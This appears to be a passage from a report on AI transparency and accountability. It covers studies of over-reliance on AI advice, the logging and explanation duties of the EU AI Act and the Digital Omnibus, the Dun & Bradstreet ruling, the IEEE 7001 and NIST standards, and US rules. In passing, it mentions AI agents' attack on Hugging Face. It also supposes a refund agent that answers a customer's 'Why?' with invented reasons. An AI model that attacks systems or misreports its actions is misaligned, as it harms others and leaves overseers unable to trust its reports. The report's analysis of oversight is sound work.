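Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accepted an AI's answer. One required people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others. A company that chooses a design by user satisfaction could easily reject the one that best reduces over-reliance.

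The third New York experiment also suggests that it helps people to make their own estimate first. Participants estimated each price before and after they saw the model, and those who could see how it worked corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the earlier experiments. They may have noticed the odd layouts before the model's details distracted them. But this compares separate experiments, so something else could have caused the improvement.

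In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of doing so. In five studies, 731 participants tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were difficult, explanations reduced over-reliance because checking the AI's route took much less work than finding one. Explanations that were harder to read helped less, and people relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

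This result shows why explanations fail so often. Anyone can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but the reasons given for refusing a loan usually don't let people check the decision, since nobody can tell from "unstable income" whether this applicant would have repaid. The clerk can still check some reasons. If the explanation gives the applicant's annual income as £2,500 and her payslip shows £2,500 a month, the clerk can catch the mistake in seconds. Mishra and colleagues mention a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on incorrect answers, probably because people could spot the inconsistencies.

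A bank could apply this by having the clerk record her own view of the application before she sees the system's answer. The system would then show its answer beside the documents behind each stated fact, and warn her about unusual cases. The bank should test this design on applications for which it already knows the right answer, and measure both how often clerks reject wrong answers and how often they accept right ones.

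### Who reads logs, audits and scores?

Explanations often go to the person handling a case, while logs, audits and test scores serve other readers who make different decisions.

| Group | What they may see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| End users, such as loan clerks | Single answers and explanations | Whether to follow this answer |
| Operators, such as engineers and risk managers | Logs, overrides and test results | Whether to keep, change or stop the system |
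| Auditors | Documents, samples of logs and their own tests | Whether the system meets a standard |
| Affected people, such as applicants | The decision, a letter and perhaps a public report | Whether to accept the decision or challenge it |

Logs help operators only if they read them. OpenAI had logs of its agents' attack on Hugging Face but still took several days to discover who was responsible. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) draws on the "trust as anti-monitoring" account, which links trust in a system with less monitoring of it. If that is right, operators may stop reading the logs of a system that has worked well for a year, and then miss a new fault introduced by an update. The bank can guard against this by requiring its staff to review a fixed number of random cases every week, however much they trust the system.

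Test scores help a bank decide whether to buy a system, but they don't show a clerk whether a particular answer is wrong. Clerks may also give test scores too little weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more than the results of large tests, and others in which early errors had more influence than later ones. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a 33% chance of getting a clerk's first five cases all right (0.8⁵). If it does, she may trust it too much, while a colleague who saw a mistake in his first case may trust the same model too little.

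Audit results often reach people indirectly. Schlicker and colleagues call an accuracy figure from a person's own test a primary cue, and a report or label based on someone else's assessment a secondary cue. Secondary cues save time and most people need them, but they can be incomplete or false, sometimes deliberately, as with Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data. The makers of a system may report only its overall accuracy, a certifier may issue a label based on that report, and a bank's director may praise the certified system to her staff. A clerk at the bank then seems to have three reasons to trust the system, but all three depend on one number from the company that sells it. An auditor who runs independent tests therefore adds much more evidence than one who checks the company's documents.

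There is little evidence on whether publishing such information changes anyone's decisions. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, concludes that researchers still don't know how to measure real and perceived trustworthiness in practice, or how to make them match. Atf and Lewis describe a case from Vienna, where residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the tool's data, methods and limits, but it had little effect on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because they believed researchers had built it, rather than a company seeking profit. That may have been a sensible reason to trust the builders' motives, but it wasn't evidence that the calculations were right.

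### Disclosure that reassures without informing

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the ideal of transparency. They argue that people can see a system without understanding it, and that those who understand it may lack the power to change it. An organisation can also hide an important fact among thousands of irrelevant ones. Information may come too early or too late, since a system can change after someone has described it. Disclosure also burdens individuals, who have to find, interpret and act on the information. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend examining the whole arrangement of technology, institutions and people, as well as the algorithm's inner workings.

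Suppose a bank publishes a 400-page audit of the model it uses to assess applicants, and the error rate for self-employed applicants is on page 312. Few applicants will read that far. A journalist might, and might get the bank to change the model. But many other readers will learn only that an audit exists and assume somebody has checked the model. The bank would do better to put the error rate on the first page and say how it will address the errors.

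Ananny and Crawford argue against relying on disclosure alone, but their criticism doesn't justify secrecy. For instance, critics of the release of GPT-6 Astra could base their arguments on the monitorability results that OpenAI had published. Disclosure is most useful when some readers have the skill to interpret it and the power to act on it.

Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust also suggests a way to test disclosures. The bank could give one group of volunteers its real audit summary and another group a version in which the system fails the main tests. If both groups rely on the system equally in a simulated task, the summary's content isn't affecting how much they rely on it. If both rely on it more than a third group that receives no summary, having a summary reassures them regardless of its content. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) similarly recommends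 choosing cues that are likely to produce warranted trust. The bank would have to tell the volunteers afterwards which summary was real.

Such a test can improve what clerks and managers learn from an audit, but it helps our applicant much less. If every lender in her town uses the same model, she can't avoid it by trusting it less. She needs a person at the bank who can examine her complaint and change the decision.

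## What do laws and standards require to be built in?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a company that lets a machine alone make an important decision about someone must generally let that person contest it and have a human review it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires companies to build certain systems so that they keep logs, users can interpret their output, and someone can test them.

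The Act applies most of these duties to "high-risk" systems and divides them between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system professionally. A bank that buys its loan system is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer. A system is high-risk if it is used for one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or assessing creditworthiness, or if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

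Paying refunds is on neither list, so the Act doesn't require the shop's agent to keep a log, however much money it moves. The main rule that does apply is that customers must know they are dealing with an AI system (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

### New dates for the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The amendment postponed these duties because the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their supervisory authorities.

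| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Safety components and regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

On 20 November 2026, Legal 500 still gave the same two main dates and noted that they are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

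A system already in use when the duties start is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so a provider can go on selling an unchanged design. A bank could therefore put a loan system into service in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules for years. The amended text doesn't say whether retraining the model every month would count as a significant change and so end the loan system's exemption.

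### What must the log contain?

The Omnibus did not change the Act's articles on logging. Under *Article 12*, in the European Commission's official online text, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or may have changed substantially, and monitor the system both after sale and in use.

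Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a crowd, have a list of minimum contents.

| Item in the log | Biometric identification | Loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic record of relevant events | Required | Required |
| Start and end of each use | Required | Not listed |
| Database searched | Required | Not listed |
| Input data | Required if the search found a match | Not listed |
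| People who verified the result | Required | Not listed |
| Model version | Not listed | Not listed |
| Protection against later changes | Not listed | Not listed |

An item that isn't listed may still be necessary for one of the three purposes. For example, nobody could monitor the loan system properly without knowing which model version made each decision. But the provider is the first to judge what is necessary, and two providers could reasonably produce very different logs. The article also doesn't specify the log format or whether a company may keep only a sample of events.

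Even the biometric list doesn't require logging inputs that produce no match. If the system fails to recognise the person it is looking for, the minimum log needn't contain the input, so an investigator could use the log to study false matches but not missed ones. Protecting the privacy of everyone else who walked past the camera is a good reason for this limit.

The practical guide *Record-Keeping*, from aai-institute, connects the first purpose to a log of inputs and outputs, identifiers for the datasets used, and records of how the model was trained. It treats detecting drift as a way to monitor the system after sale. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system-level logs aren't enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. This is a convincing account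 of what investigators need, but it is less convincing as a reading of the law, since Article 12 explicitly requires the names of human checkers only for biometric systems.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as Article 26 does for deployers. According to RGPD's *Article 26*, an unofficial copy, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change it. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

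Keeping records for six months would be too short for the bank's test of wrongful refusals, because the applicants it approves at random may take years to repay. If the bank had deleted the inputs by then, it could not learn much from the repayments. The Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years, so the description of how a system was supposed to work may be kept nine and a half years longer than the record of what it did.

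Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that many teams think an organisational chart proves they have done this. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state when that person must intervene and what they may decide, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

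### Who has a right to an explanation?

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and that explain how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider can sell a system without that ability.

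According to RGPD's *Article 86*, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of most Annex III systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As the European Commission's *Article 26* summary notes, deployers must also tell people that such a system is involved. Otherwise, few people would know to ask for an explanation.

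The bank could probably list the features with the largest Shapley values and call them the main elements. For our applicant, this list would omit the second job, which had a Shapley value of zero even though it decided her case. Article 86 sets no test that would catch the omission. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts adopt that reading, a list without the second job should not satisfy Article 86.

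It is uncertain when anyone can first use the right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* says the right starts on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't change that date. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027. The exemption for older systems may also mean that the right never applies to them.

Until then, and often afterwards, people have to rely on the GDPR. *Article 86(3)* gives the new right only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and a commentary from AlgoSoc describes it as standing in the shadow of the GDPR's equivalent. The GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can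 itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Having a person formally make the final decision therefore doesn't always take a case outside the GDPR rule. Article 86 matters most where a person actually weighs the system's output before deciding.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

On 27 February 2025, the Court explained the term "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. The agency objected that its method was a trade secret.

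The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that particular result. It had to do so concisely and in a form the customer could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

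This is a counterfactual explanation, and the refusal letter that names the second job would be a good example. The Court mentioned it as an option but didn't require it. The words "actually applied" may matter more in the long run, because they rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the calculation. A bank that copies a language model's written reasoning into its letters would have trouble showing that the letters meet this standard.

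The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't generally exclude access to trade secrets, as an Austrian provision had. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI itself decided which confidential details to remove from the report.

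The ruling has practical limits because the person has to know about the right, ask for the explanation, and possibly go to court over a €10 contract.

### Who has to test the system?

The AI Act relies on testing to establish how often a system goes wrong. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, much as a bank should set its limit for wrongful refusals before a trial. The Act doesn't set the numbers itself, but it requires accuracy to be "appropriate" and the provider to declare it in the instructions. A provider could therefore declare a figure that covers only approved borrowers and leaves out wrongful refusals.

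Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider does this check itself. The Omnibus confirms that biometric systems are the only Annex III systems whose assessment currently involves an outside body. A supplier could therefore sell the bank a loan system that nobody independent had examined.

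Providers must monitor their systems after sale under a written plan. The Omnibus dropped a compulsory template for this plan and instead calls for Commission guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. Credit providers will have three months to use this guidance before their duties begin.

Providers also have to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them, and within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include grave harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Discovering that the model discriminates against women might count, but an ordinary mistaken refusal wouldn't.

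The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over some systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order companies to explain their systems and give access to them, require them to preserve data, and inspect their premises. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers could produce much better evidence than a voluntary investigation. They don't extend to the bank's loan system, because financial supervisors usually oversee the systems banks provide. In Germany that supervisor is BaFin, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

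### The European standards

A legal duty to record "relevant" events gives engineers little guidance, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that the provider meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Two of the planned standards directly concern observability. ISO/IEC 24970 covers event logging in AI systems and includes a common model for the information in a log. EN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, so it should make Articles 12 and 13 more concrete.

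Neither was ready as a harmonised standard in October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work. They were still developing the rest, including those that would specify what a company must record.

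Certificates have a similar bias. Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks whether the company has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks. The certificate is useful when assessing a supplier, but a bank can't infer from it how often the supplier's loan model is wrong.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

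IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association, is more specific. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal cases. Developers choose a level for each group, and an assessor can check whether the system reaches it. Alan Winfield, who proposed the ethical black box for robots, chaired the group that wrote the standard.

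| Level for users | What the system or its makers provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Documentation with example situations and the behaviour to expect |
| 2 | Interactive training in which users can practise |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest action, on request |
| 4 | A brief, immediate account of what the system would do in a given situation, on request |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

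At level 3, for example, a customer who has just received £90 for £120 headphones can press a button marked "Why?". The refund agent replies that it deducted 25% because she returned them more than 14 days after delivery. An assessor can test this by making a series of dummy refunds, pressing the button after each one, and checking whether a short explanation appears immediately.

The explanation would accurately describe what the agent did, even though the agent had used an expired policy. A customer who knows the current 30-day rule could spot the mistake immediately. At level 4, before sending anything back, she could ask what she would receive after 20 days.

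The assessor should also compare the explanations with the traces, because an agent could answer every press of the button promptly with an invented reason. The standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of an action, but checking this takes much more work than checking that the button responds.

### NIST's framework and principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the framework, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the result means to the user. Companies can adapt the framework to almost any system, but it sets no minimum logging requirement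 or pass mark that an outsider could use to fail them.

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a better checklist for a requirement. A system should give reasons for its output, make them understandable to the people who receive them, and ensure that they correctly reflect how it produced the output. It should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it is confident enough in its output. European law clearly covers the first two principles, and the Court's words "actually applied" come close to the third. The AI Act comes nearest to the fourth by requiring providers to describe a system's limits in the instructions. A loan model could still score a kind of applicant absent from its training data without warning the clerk.

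### How American rules differ

The EU's high-risk rules apply mainly according to what a system is used for, while recent American state laws on advanced AI apply mainly according to who built the model.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to hire any. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

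Neither law would help a refused loan applicant, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an older federal law, entitles applicants to the specific main reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. California's privacy regulator has also adopted rules that let people ask about the logic of some automated decisions from 2027. The rules let companies leave trade secrets out of their answers, whereas in the EU an authority or a court would decide whether a company could do so.

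New York City has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to select staff must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results.

| Rule | Who has to act | Main evidence | Who checks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Providers and deployers | Logs, documentation and tests | The provider |
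| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Safety plans, model reports and incident reports | The developer |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use hiring tools | Annual bias audit | An independent auditor |

The New York audit is independent but narrow. Its main figure is the ratio between the rates at which the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit doesn't have to show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. The EU's rules require much broader evidence but usually let the provider judge it.

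### Do the rules fit agents?

All these laws assume that someone can identify a system, its purpose and the company responsible for it. That is harder to do when the loan agent queries credit bureaus and exchanges documents with other agents.

| Participant | Position under the AI Act | Must it have an Article 12 log? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's loan agent | High-risk, because it assesses creditworthiness | Yes |
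| A credit bureau's scoring system | High-risk for the same reason | Yes, separately |
| The fraud-checking company's agent | Outside the credit category, which excludes fraud detection | Probably not |
| The applicant's own agent | She uses it privately, so she isn't a deployer | No |

If a figure on her payslip changes while the fraud checker has it, the error may occur at the one company in the chain that has no duty to record it. No rule requires anyone to join the companies' records or provides a common identifier for the task.

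The Omnibus strengthens the duties between companies. A provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This works if the bank chooses its suppliers in advance, but less well if the agent finds a new tool during a task and uses it within seconds, before anyone can make a written agreement. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

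Another rule applies when a company turns a general system into a high-risk one. If the bank buys a general office agent and sets it to judge loan applications, the bank becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original maker must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the bank responsible for a system it can't examine. The sensible response would be not to use that agent for loans, which may be what the rule is meant to achieve.

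Under the Act, the provider is also expected to know what it is assessing. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. An agent that keeps a memory can behave differently over time even if nobody changes its code or model. The Act doesn't specify whether a harmful note in that memory is a modification, a malfunction or ordinary use.

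The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a list of codes that show which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. The code may help a provider find a qualified assessor, but it doesn't change what an agent has to record.

### Evidence of compliance and enforcement

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, because those duties haven't taken effect. Germany has named its authorities, but other member states are behind. Andres Ojaver, an Estonian legal consultant, says in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) that member states are still setting up the bodies that will supervise the market.

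New York City's law has been in force since 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tools. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

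In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city department in charge of enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and identified only one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The EU has avoided part of this problem. A provider that believes its Annex III system poses no significant risk, and so isn't high-risk, must document its reasons, register the system in a public database and show the assessment to authorities on request. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. European inspectors will therefore have a list of companies that claim this exemption, which New York's inspectors lack. The list will be useful only if the new authorities have enough staff to check the claims, and it won't include companies that never considered whether the Act applied to them.
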